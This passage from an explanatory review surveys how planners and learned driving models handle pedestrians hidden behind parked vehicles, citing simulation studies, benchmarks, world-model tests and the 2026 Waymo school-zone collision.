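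Designers can avoid putting a price on injury by setting a limit on the probability of a collision. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. Pedestrians walked out from behind a parked truck at 1 m/s, about six seconds apart. The team first simulated many drives from each position and speed to find the probability Ψ of passing safely. If Ψ is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk the designers tolerate, the car keeps its cruising speed. Otherwise it changes speed by as little as it can while satisfying

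rate of change of Ψ ≥ 0.2 × (1 − ε − Ψ)

The further safety falls below the target, the faster the car has to restore it. The table shows two of the settings, each with 50 drives per method. The tolerated risk was 10% in the first and 5% in the second.

| Method | Safe drives and time, starting 180 m away at 2 m/s | Safe drives and time, starting 120 m away at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on collision probability | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s |
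| Braking whenever there is any estimated risk | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s |
| Worst-case sets (*OA-MPC*) | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s |
| Always stopping before the crossing | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s |
| Steady speed, braking only for visible pedestrians | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s |

In the first setting, the new method took about half as long as a method that brakes for any risk. Their safety records differed by a single collision, which could be due to chance. The worst-case sets should have prevented every collision, but the software's model of the car's motion was slightly wrong.

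A car that hit someone on one pass in 50 would be intolerable on a real street, though few streets have a pedestrian emerging every six seconds. The new method's calculations also used the same pattern of arrivals as the simulated street, an advantage that no real car has. When Wang and colleagues changed the pattern, the car drove at different speeds.

### Updating the probability as the view opens

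The chance that someone is behind the van should change as the car approaches and sees more. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical description of this kind of problem, in which the planner cannot observe everything that matters. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the scene. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) sets out the basic loop. The car takes the action with the best expected result, observes what happens, updates its belief and repeats. The update is Bayes' rule with an extra step for movement:

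new belief in s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) × sum over s of P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s

Suppose the chance of a hidden child is 1 in 500, and the child is equally likely to be anywhere in the blind area. If half of that area comes into view and is empty, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000, provided the child stays still.

The car can speed this up by moving sideways. Suppose a child stands 2 m beyond the front of the van and half a metre in from its outer side. A camera that passes 1.9 m from the van first sees the child from 9.6 m away. If the car moves out another metre, the camera first sees the child from 13.6 m away, about half a second earlier at 30 km/h. In a full POMDP solution, the value of such a move includes the benefit of the better decisions it makes possible.

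Full solutions are usually too hard to compute. In *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019) divided the scene into about 1.5 million possible states and assumed that all uncertainty would disappear after the planner's next step. This makes the problem manageable, but the calculation assigns no value to moving for a better view, because it assumes the information will arrive anyway.

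The planner was tested in simulation on pedestrian scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, with the car's preferred speed set to 50 km/h. The tests also included scenes in which the car did not need to brake.

| System | Collisions | Emergency stops | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking alone | 3 | 24 | 43.5 km/h |
| POMDP planner alone | 0 | 0 | 30.2 km/h |
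| Both together | 0 | 4 | 32.7 km/h |

With emergency braking as a backup, the planner could pass the obstacle faster. But Schratter and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest average speed without collisions in these same scenarios, so the lack of collisions is weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere. Raising one of those settings, the probability that a pedestrian would appear, made the car slower and reduced the number of emergency stops.

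A planner can also wrongly rule out a hidden pedestrian. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) represents the planner's belief with 100 samples, each a guess about whether a pedestrian is there and how they will move. In one version, the software discarded samples in which the pedestrian had already walked out, because they conflicted with the empty road. The estimated probability of a pedestrian fell to zero while the area was still hidden. The car accelerated, and when a pedestrian came into view after about 4.2 seconds, it hit them. The improved version moves the imagined pedestrian back to the starting point for as long as that point stays hidden. An empty road is only weak evidence that nobody is behind the van, because a child may be standing still there.

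Chen and colleagues also varied the belief the planner started with, running 600 simulations for each value.

| Initial belief that a pedestrian is there | Collisions | Average time to pass safely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 20% | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 40% | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 80% | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

For comparison, a car that always slowed to a fixed low speed near the obstacle had a collision rate of 41.3%. In all five types of scenario a pedestrian entered the road, so even 80% was too low, and the results don't show how much time the planner would waste at vans with nobody behind them.

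They also don't show how it would behave with a realistic belief. If each of 100 samples has a 1 in 500 chance of containing a child, there is an 82% chance that none does, in which case the planner will ignore the danger completely. Nyberg and colleagues point out that planners based on random samples handle rare events poorly. Engineers can reduce the problem by always including some samples with a child and giving them a low weight.

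### Learning from other drivers

Someone else on the road may be able to see what the car cannot. If an oncoming car brakes beside the van, its driver may have seen a child. *People as Sensors* (2017) turns this idea into an algorithm. It uses recordings of people's driving to train a model that predicts a driver's actions from what is in front of them, then runs the model in reverse to infer from a driver's actions what is probably in front of them.

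This example uses invented numbers for the van. Suppose the chance that a child is about to step out is 1 in 500, and oncoming drivers brake 80% of the time when a child is about to do so and 2% of the time otherwise. If an oncoming car brakes, the chance rises to about 7%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,400. Relying on that lower figure is risky, because drivers often fail to check such places.

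*Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) uses neural networks to combine evidence from several drivers into a map of what the hidden area probably contains. Each hidden cell of the map starts with a 50% chance of being occupied. This is a common way to represent ignorance, but a planner that treated it as the actual probability would be extremely cautious. If the chance of a child in the example started at 50%, seeing the car brake would raise it to 98%.

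Other networks learn to predict danger from the scene itself. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) trains a network to map the risk around the car, including risk from hidden areas, and gives the map to a planner. The researchers added generated scenarios to the training data. These can make up for a lack of dangerous moments in ordinary recordings, but if such moments are more common in training than on the road, the network may learn to overestimate the risk.

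### A model of how drivers handle uncertainty

The methods so far are meant to control cars. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, instead tried to explain why human drivers slow down near an obstacle. Engström and several of the others work at Waymo, a driverless-car company. Their model uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to minimise a quantity called free energy. The simulated driver compares possible plans for the next four seconds and chooses the one with the lowest

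expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value measures how well the expected results match the driver's preferences, such as keeping near the speed limit, braking gently and avoiding a collision. Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn. If one look will settle whether a pedestrian is there, and the driver thinks the probability is p, the expected information in bits is

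−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 0.72 bits when p is 20%, 0.02 bits when it is 1 in 500, and zero when the driver is certain that nobody is there.

In the simulations, the driver approached a parked vehicle at 36 km/h. With a 20% belief that a pedestrian was behind it, the driver slowed down, then sped up after seeing that the space behind the vehicle was empty. When the model allowed sideways movement, the driver also moved left and saw the space after about two seconds instead of three. With a belief of zero, the driver did not slow down or move left. Engström and colleagues compare this driver to a novice who has not yet learned what tends to happen on the road.

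The driver slowed to avoid a possible collision (pragmatic value) and moved left to gather information. At a probability of 1 in 500, the driver has much less to learn from looking, so caution in such a model would depend mainly on how strongly the driver wants to avoid a collision.

Engström and colleagues compared the simulated driver with human data only for a second task, in which the driver kept looking away from the road, as if texting. They did not compare its behaviour near the parked vehicle. Like people in earlier studies, the distracted simulated driver slowed down, wandered more within the lane and made more large steering corrections. In a narrower lane, it took shorter glances away. The model matched the direction of these effects, but the researchers had set its parameters by hand.

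In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) tested a later version more thoroughly, but only with visible vehicles. When a car ahead braked, the model's response times depended on the gap between the cars, much as people's did. In another test, an oncoming car swerved into the driver's lane. When it headed straight for the driver, most people in a driving simulator in Leeds crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. The model's crash rate fell to 51.6% when it could evaluate ten times as many plans.

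The researchers adjusted the parameters by hand to fit these two situations, then kept them unchanged for a third, in which a car turned into the driver's path at a junction. This is a fairer test than fitting each situation separately, but it doesn't establish whether the model correctly explains why people slow down near parked vans.

The later model also has a prior that other drivers will follow the rules until they visibly break them. This prior keeps the model from braking for every car that could conceivably swerve, but it sometimes made the model wait too long for the oncoming car to return to its own lane.

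### Where the probabilities come from

In most of this work, the researchers chose the probabilities themselves. Schratter and colleagues tuned theirs, and Engström and colleagues assumed 20%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could estimate the probability, for example by giving a high value when a bus has stopped at a crosswalk, but they did not test this.

A company could instead count how often people step out from behind parked vehicles. To record ten cases, it would need about 5,000 passes if the chance is 1 in 500 per pass, or about a million if the chance is 1 in 100,000. Even ten cases would leave an uncertainty of about a third in the estimate, and the company would need separate counts for different kinds of street and times of day.

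The speed example suggests that rough estimates are still useful. If the software estimated the chance at school drop-off as 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 500, it would choose about 18 km/h instead of 10, which is too fast but much better than 30.

Using one average for every street is worse. Suppose one pass in 100 is at school drop-off. The average chance is then about 1 in 33,000, and a car that used this average everywhere would drive at 27 km/h, slightly too slowly on ordinary streets and far too fast outside the school. Assuming the worst everywhere also loses more time than it saves. With the original figure of 100 hours, driving at 10 km/h on an ordinary street wastes about 11 seconds per pass, or about 18 minutes over 99 ordinary passes, while the saving on the one pass by the school is less than three minutes.

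Setting the probability of a hidden pedestrian to exactly zero is the most dangerous choice because Bayes' rule can never raise it. Even if a ball rolled out from behind the van, the software would calculate that no child could be there, and the vehicle would not slow down until one came into view. An emergency braking system is a useful backup because it needs no estimate of who might be hidden, but it can act only once someone is visible. In Schratter and colleagues' tests, it allowed three collisions when it worked alone.

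## Do learned driving models slow down for pedestrians they cannot see?

The planners described so far slow down beside a parked van because engineers gave them a rule or a probability. A driving model is a neural network that turns camera images, and sometimes other inputs, into a planned path or control commands. It has to learn from examples that a child may be behind the van. Some driving models also write out their reasoning because developers built them from vision-language models.

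A network can pass one test of knowledge about hidden pedestrians and fail another. It may describe a hidden danger when a researcher asks about it, but fail to identify the right danger without being told that one exists. It may also identify the danger correctly and still plan to pass the van at full speed, leaving the child at risk.

### Describing a hidden road user when asked

Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026), in *What's Hidden Matters*, tested whether vision-language models can describe hidden road users who matter to the car. To find suitable scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, they ran a planner twice. One plan took account of every road user and the other only of the visible ones. The planner gives a probability p to each place the car might be at each future moment, so the difference between the plans is

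difference = sum over moments and places of p(all) × ln(p(all) / p(visible))

Suppose a planner with information about a child behind a van assigns a 90% probability to stopping and 10% to driving on, and a planner without that information assigns the reverse. The difference is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.8. The difference is zero for a child behind a garden wall who does not affect the plan. Chahe and colleagues ranked hidden road users by how much revealing each one would reduce the difference, and built the test from the 250 validation scenes with the largest differences.

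The models had to give seven facts about the hidden road user, including what it was, what hid it, which of eight directions it was in and how urgent the danger was. The best of 18 untuned models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, averaged 44.0%, and InternVL3.5-8B averaged 43.8%. After training on 1,000 similar scenes, InternVL3.5-14B reached 59.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose to 47.8%, higher than the untuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is 24 times its size.

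Some of this improvement has little to do with foresight. The smallest InternVL3.5 model's score rose from 9.2% to 54.5% with training, but it had previously scored zero on six of the seven facts, probably because it did not answer in the required form. After training, its urgency scores were exactly what it would get by always giving the most common answer.

The reference answers are also uncertain because GPT-5 wrote them after being told the true type and position of the hidden road user, so its explanations may cite clues that nobody could have used without being told the answer. Road users counted as "hidden" when less than 40% visible, so a model could sometimes recognise a truck from its visible corner. That is easier than suspecting a child is behind a van when no part of the child is in view.

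### Picking out the right danger

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, tested AI models using only frames from before the danger became visible. They collected 523 driving scenes in which a precursor, such as a car ahead braking for no obvious reason, came before a hazard. The median gap between precursor and hazard was 1.63 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 23 m. Each model received five frames and had to describe the scene, identify the precursor, infer the danger and recommend an action. Another AI model, Qwen-VL-max, scored the answers from 0 to 1 using experts' accounts of what had happened.

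| Model | Right danger, before training | Right danger, after | Good advice, before training | Good advice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
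| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Training raised the seven models' average score for advice from 0.42 to 0.80, but raised their average score for identifying the danger only from 0.28 to 0.38. The test set had about 78 scenes, so each model's score for identifying the danger is uncertain by roughly 0.09.

A model can give good advice without identifying the danger. Every scene in the collection contained a hazard, so "slow down and keep to the lane" was usually sensible, even though the scoring penalised unnecessary braking. Liu and colleagues examined poor answers from the trained Qwen3-VL-8B and found that 80.6% misstated a road user's position or action. In scenes with a blind spot at a crosswalk or junction, the same model's advice improved with training but its identification of the danger got worse, although that comparison included scenes from the training data.

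The answers also took so long that, in a typical scene, the hazard would already have appeared. On a data-centre graphics processor, Qwen3-VL-8B needed 2.35 seconds to produce the full chain of reasoning and 2.02 seconds to recommend an action directly.

Models do badly in a different way when some scenes contain no hazard. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three models 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh, 445 of which showed a major hazard. Always answering "hazard" would have been right 89.0% of the time.

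| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | MiniCPM-V-4.6 | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hazard | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 41.0% |
| Immediate or latent | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 80.8% |
| Complete set of actions | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% | – |

The three models scored between 88.0% and 89.2% at judging whether there was a hazard, no better than always giving the same answer. MiniCPM-V-4.6 never described a hazard as latent, and InternVL3-8B did not recognise any of the 58 most serious hazards as serious. All three often recommended slowing down or preparing to brake, but they rarely chose more specific actions such as watching the space behind an obstruction.

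The timing scores depend on a subtle judgement, because a single photograph does not show how fast anything is moving. Four students wrote the reference answers, each labelling a quarter of the photographs. Two of them then checked the whole set, including their own work. Al Maruf and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how closely independent people would agree, so nobody knows what score a careful driver would get.

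The other two studies also lack drivers' answers to the same questions. Crundall's drivers had to predict what would happen next too, but they watched different clips and were scored differently, so their scores can't serve as a baseline. None of the three studies tested models close to the strongest of 2026. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested stronger ones by having GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 steer a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park. The car could keep moving while a model was still processing. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past halfway. The course tested control under time pressure and had no hazards hidden behind the cones.

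### Crashes with people who step out

Researchers can test a driving model in two ways. In an open-loop test, they score its plans on fixed recordings, so a bad plan has no consequences. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions move the car and change what its cameras show next.

In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests of two driving models in the CARLA simulator. LEAD uses cameras, lidar and radar, while SimLingo is a vision-language model that uses only cameras. Fifteen routes involved people hidden from view, such as a child behind a stationary bus or a construction worker running out from behind a machine. LEAD's lidar and radar could not detect what was behind the bus. LEAD had a collision on nine of these routes and SimLingo on six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

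Both models also reacted badly to people in plain view. In one scene on a stormy night, a child ran across the road and was visible to LEAD's cameras for 1.2 seconds before the impact. LEAD alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 21 km/h. SimLingo approached faster, had the child in view for 0.65 seconds and hit the child at 36 km/h. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested seven other driving models and found that their average score fell from 88.8 to 47.4 when dangerous pedestrians were added to reconstructed streets. The models still kept to the drivable part of the road but hit people.

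Crashes like these do not show whether a model slowed down before the person appeared. To find out, researchers have to record the model's speed beside the obstruction and compare it with its speed in a scene where nobody steps out.

### Slowing before the pedestrian appears

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They built 3D reconstructions of 140 streets from nuScenes, inserted a parked vehicle into each and had a pedestrian walk out from behind its far end. They paired each scene with a control that had the same street and vehicle but no pedestrian. The final test used 200 pairs from 20 streets that the models had not trained on, and the pedestrian was a child in 40 of these pairs.

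A scripted expert drove the car in the example drives. It slowed to 4 m/s (14 km/h) before reaching the parked vehicle, whether or not a pedestrian was there. When someone appeared, it waited half a second and then braked to stop one metre short. If d is the number of seconds until the car would reach the pedestrian's path, this requires a deceleration of

a = 4² / (2 × (4d − 2 − 1)) = 8 / (4d − 3)

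where 4d is the distance in metres, 2 is the distance covered while waiting and 1 is the margin. With d at 1.5 seconds, the pedestrian is 6 m away and gentle braking of 2.7 m/s² is enough. A car still travelling at 30 km/h would cover 4.2 of those 6 m before braking began. Even braking at 7 m/s², it would hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h.

The models were AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which are built on vision-language models, and LAW, which is not. Luo and colleagues tested the models as they were, then trained them for five rounds on the expert's drives, generating more scenes of whichever difficulty each model failed most often. The table gives the open-loop results before and after this training.

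| | AutoVLA | ReCogDrive | LAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that avoid the pedestrian | 0.261 → 0.579 | 0.390 → 0.765 | 0.967 → 0.791 |
| Slowing beforehand | 0.100 → 0.575 | 0.297 → 0.631 | 1.000 → 0.872 |
| Braking when the pedestrian appears | 0.090 → 0.115 | 0.045 → 0.185 | 0.035 → 0.550 |
| Progress when there is no pedestrian | 0.751 → 0.914 | 0.884 → 0.733 | 0.113 → 0.872 |

The score for slowing beforehand is the share of plans in which the car is moving at 4.5 m/s or less by the time the expert reaches 4 m/s. The original AutoVLA met this standard in one plan out of ten and ReCogDrive in three out of ten. LAW's perfect score is misleading because it hardly moved, which also explains why it avoided nearly every pedestrian.

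The scores may make AutoVLA and ReCogDrive look better than they are. Luo and colleagues asked for plans at two moments, when the expert began to slow and when it was halfway through slowing. Both models receive the car's current speed and acceleration, so at the second moment they could score by continuing the slowdown the expert had begun.

The models remained poor at braking for a pedestrian who had just appeared. A model succeeded if the plan it made at that moment was at least a metre shorter than its plan for the same scene without the pedestrian. This test is demanding because only a small part of the person may be in view. ReCogDrive also uses only the front camera, whereas a pedestrian counted as visible if any of three cameras showed them. But LAW scored 0.550 after training, so the images often contained enough evidence to act on.

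The paired controls were also essential in training. When Luo and colleagues trained ReCogDrive without them, its plans avoided the pedestrian 94.4% of the time, but it did this by braking almost everywhere. Its progress on streets without a pedestrian fell to 22.4% of the expert's.

### When the model controls the car

Plans that look safer on a recording do not always make the car safer, so Luo and colleagues next had the models drive the car in 163 of the scene pairs. Every half second, each model made a new plan and the car carried out the first half second of it.

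| Model | Training | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original | 35.6% | 59.5% |
| AutoVLA | Open-loop | 74.9% | 22.7% |
| AutoVLA | Open-loop, then closed-loop | 12.3% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Original | 43.6% | 15.3% |
| ReCogDrive | Open-loop | 9.8% | 42.9% |
| ReCogDrive | Open-loop, then closed-loop | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| LAW | Original | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LAW | Open-loop | 0.0% | 22.7% |
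| LAW | Open-loop, then closed-loop | 1.8% | 42.3% |

Open-loop training more than doubled the share of AutoVLA's plans that avoided the pedestrian in the open-loop test, but it also more than doubled the model's collisions in closed loop. In the open-loop test, the expert drove the car and had already slowed it by the time the pedestrian appeared, whereas in closed loop AutoVLA had to slow the car itself. Part of the explanation may be that AutoVLA kept planning to brake in two seconds' time, with each new plan postponing the braking again. Closed-loop training addressed this by letting the model drive, recording where it ended up and showing it what the expert would have done from there.

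Luo and colleagues also had three versions of ReCogDrive control a van's speed in an empty car park. A child-sized dummy on a wheeled board, pulled by a rope, crossed from behind a parked vehicle. The original model passed safely in one of five trials, the open-loop version in four and the closed-loop version in two. If the original and open-loop versions were equally safe, a gap this large would still arise about one time in five.

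The closed-loop version was the safest in simulation, so its result on the track is surprising. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training improved the first step of each plan at the expense of the rest. The van needed about 0.8 seconds to compute a plan, so it may have depended more on the later steps than the simulated car did.

The open-loop version may not have been anticipating the dummy. Its median speed when the dummy appeared was 2.87 m/s, compared with 3.98 m/s for the original model, which looks like anticipatory slowing. But if so, it should have slowed just as much in the control trials, which had the same parked vehicle but no dummy. The median of its lowest speeds in those trials was 3.91 m/s. The difference between the trials with and without the dummy may be chance, since there were five of each. The rope across the car's path could also have revealed the dummy.

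### Does the written reasoning control the car?

A driving model can write "a pedestrian may emerge, so I will slow down" without planning to slow down. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested this by removing or replacing inputs to the model's path planner. Removing the written reasoning barely changed the paths of two driving models as long as the planner still had the images and the car's recent motion. The paper calls the reasoning "ornamental" and concludes that these models produce it alongside the path but don't use it to choose the path.

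*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compared models' stated directions with their planned paths. For two Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning before planning, the stated direction, left or right, gave almost no information about which side the path reached. AutoVLA's paths matched its stated directions much more closely. But AutoVLA slowed for parked vehicles in only one plan out of ten, so a model whose actions match its stated reasoning is not necessarily cautious.

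Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps. *C-CoT* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe the scene, estimate the risk and consider the results of accelerating, braking or holding its speed before choosing a path. Without these steps, the share of paths that led to a collision rose from 3.52% to 4.72%, a difference of about six examples in a validation set of about 500. The examples came from simulated crashes between vehicles at junctions, and the tests were open-loop.

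Training a model to describe dangers may also make its internal activity more useful for planning, regardless of the words it produces. Liu and colleagues fed the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B into a small planner and scored its plans on a general open-loop driving test, which was not about hidden pedestrians. Asking the untrained model to reason about precursors made almost no difference, with scores of 67.11 and 67.13 out of 100. Training the model on precursors raised the score to 71.09.

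A driving model may fail to brake because it does not represent the hazard internally, or because it does but the representation does not affect its path. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) draws this distinction and argues that driving models that reason can fail in the second way. Better images or more training on descriptions could help a model that does not represent the hazard, but a model that represents it and still does not brake needs training that links the representation to braking.

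### Why copying drivers may not teach the reason for slowing

Most driving models learn to plan by imitating what human drivers did next. Suppose a driver slows beside the van because a child might be there. The recording contains the images and the falling speed, but not the reason. The network has to predict the slowing from its inputs, and the car's own motion is often the best predictor. Once the car has begun to brake, its speed and acceleration predict most of what the driver will do over the next second, so the van is needed only to predict when the slowing begins.

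Moments when a driver slows for a pedestrian who might be hidden are rare. If a driver slows for a parked van once every ten minutes and the decision takes one second, it makes up one second in every 600 of training data. A network that misses all of these moments loses very little accuracy on average. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* cites earlier work in which models given only the car's own motion did surprisingly well on open-loop tests. It also cites work in which severely damaging the images hardly changed the models' plans, while altering the speed reading changed them a great deal.

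The human driving that the network learns from is also inconsistent. Many experienced drivers do not look past the front of a parked truck, so a network that copies them will often drive past without slowing. When drivers do slow, they may be responding to a narrow lane, a speed bump or the car ahead. A driver may even have seen a child's feet under a parked van that were too small to register on camera. The network could learn to associate the slowing with anything in the image, whether or not it caused the driver to slow.

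A scripted expert removes the inconsistency because it slows at every inserted vehicle. But a network can copy this expert perfectly without knowing anything about pedestrians, by learning to drive at 4 m/s beside a vehicle parked close to its lane. The expert slowed just as much where a pedestrian was unlikely as where one was likely, so the training did not require the models to distinguish between the two. Their low rates of unnecessary braking, at most 1.3% for AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, do not show that they can, because Luo and colleagues counted braking as unnecessary only if the car went at least 1 m/s slower than the expert, which had already slowed down.

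The models may have learned something even narrower, which is to slow down only for vehicles inserted into the reconstructed streets. Training also included the same streets without an inserted vehicle, and there the correct answer was whatever the human driver had done. An inserted vehicle was therefore always a signal to slow to 4 m/s, but a vehicle already parked on the street was not. A network could tell the two apart by small flaws in the inserted images. ReCogDrive's results on real images are consistent with this. On recordings from the car park, open-loop training raised its score for slowing beforehand only from 0.320 to 0.369, compared with 0.297 to 0.631 in simulation. AutoVLA's score rose from 0.220 to 0.576 on the same recordings, so the problem does not affect every model equally.

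### Keeping the van and changing the street

To test whether a model has a prior about pedestrians, researchers could place the same parked van where someone is likely to be behind it, such as outside a school at drop-off, and where someone is unlikely to be, such as beside a high fence on a road with no pavement. The lane, the gap, the light and the car's starting speed would be identical, and nobody would step out. Each street would also need a version without the van, because a model might slow down near schools regardless of the van.

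The speeds in this table are invented. Each is a speed a car might be going when it reaches the van, or the place where the van would be, after approaching at 30 km/h.

| What the model has learned | School, van | School, no van | Fence, van | Fence, no van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| To slow beside parked vehicles | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| To slow near schools | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
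| To slow for both, separately | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| To slow where a hidden pedestrian is likely | 15 | 30 | 28 | 30 |

The telling quantity is how much more the van slows the car at the school than at the fence:

extra slowing = (school, no van − school, van) − (fence, no van − fence, van)

This is 13 km/h in the last row and zero in all the others. A model that slows separately for vans and for schools drives more slowly outside the school than any other model, so a test using only that scene would wrongly rank it highest for foresight.

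A stronger test would use many contexts, including some absent from the training data, because a model tested on only one pair of streets might have memorised the combination of a school sign and a van. For example, a ball could roll out from behind the van, or a bus could stand at a stop with its doors open instead of parked and empty in a depot. If the car slowed more where someone was actually more likely to emerge, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation. The model would have to control the car, because AutoVLA's open-loop results pointed in the wrong direction. Human drivers could take the same test to provide the baseline that the studies of description lack.

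Luo and colleagues' method could produce such scenes, since it already inserts vehicles and people into reconstructed streets. Their control scenes keep the street and the vehicle but remove the pedestrian. This shows whether a model overreacts when nobody appears, but not whether it treats a pedestrian as more likely in one place than another.

### Remembering someone who walked behind the van

If the cameras saw a boy walk behind the van, the car needs a memory of him more than a prior about streets. Some researchers hope that networks will acquire such memory by learning to predict video. Networks trained this way are often called world models, and LAW plans with a simple one.

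In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video to predict the content of hidden regions. They made simple animations in which a ball moved along a row and entered a hidden strip. In one version of each animation the ball kept moving inside the strip, and in the other it vanished. They then checked which version was closer to V-JEPA 2's prediction for the strip.

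In the first quarter-second after the ball disappeared, the prediction from one of the larger versions of V-JEPA 2 was closer to "ball present" in 92% of 60 animations. In the next quarter-second, it was closer in none of them. But a boy who walks behind a van is out of sight for several seconds. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the prediction was closer to "ball present" 41% of the time on average, whereas copying the last visible frame would have scored at least 97%.

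The network kept some trace of the ball, because its predictions still differed slightly from those for animations that had never contained one. It did better when more of the surrounding picture was hidden, as in its original training, and in that condition one version kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds. Xie and Alanwar suggest that when the surroundings are visible, the network fills in the hidden area from what is next to it at that instant and makes little use of earlier frames.

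Other designs failed in different ways. VideoMAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, retained almost no information about hidden objects. Cosmos, which predicts video piece by piece, retained information about a stationary hidden object for more than two seconds, but lost it when a moving container carried the object away.

Training can quickly add the missing expectation. After 3,000 training steps on animations of balls in boxes, V-JEPA 2 predicted that the ball would still be in the box in every test animation, up from 5% of them before. Training on ordinary video in which parts of the picture were hidden from some moment onwards extended its memory of a moving ball to 1.1 seconds. But for much of the time after that, its predictions matched a ball that had stopped where it was last seen. A car relying on such predictions would place the boy at the end of the van where he disappeared,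 when he was about to step out at the other end.

Standard tests can miss these failures. V-JEPA 2 scored 84.2% on a benchmark that tests whether physically impossible videos surprise a network more than possible ones, even though it lost track of the moving ball within 0.3 seconds. Training on scenes with boxes raised the score to 93.3%, but so did training on scenes without boxes, which did not teach the network that the ball stays inside the box.

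Networks that generate realistic video have similar problems. *MemoBench* (2026) compared ten of them and found that none reliably kept track of objects that had passed out of view. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe objects that vanish behind an obstruction and reappear in impossible places. They trained a network on 1.5 million animations of hidden, falling and colliding objects, then asked 20 people to compare its videos with those of 13 other models. Their network ranked third, and its rating implies that people would prefer its videos to those of the top-rated model about 44% of the time. These ratings are relative, so they do not measure how often any model kept track of a hidden object.

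None of these experiments used a driving model on a street. A car can also store a pedestrian's last known position in ordinary software, without relying on a network's memory.

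## What have driverless cars on public roads shown?

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car with no passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents in the US, reconstructed the event from video in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle on the side away from the Waymo, then quickly crossed the road through the gap between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead of it.

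The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

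There were other precursors besides the SUV. The road safety agency NHTSA (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in its notice opening investigation PE26001. It describes the SUV as double-parked too, whereas the NTSB places it in the queue. The Waymo had also just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. NHTSA is therefore investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", including how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off time.

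Neither agency has announced a conclusion. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing, and *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, a Reuters report in Claims Journal dated 9 November 2026, mentions NHTSA's investigation without giving an outcome.

### A human driver at the same speed

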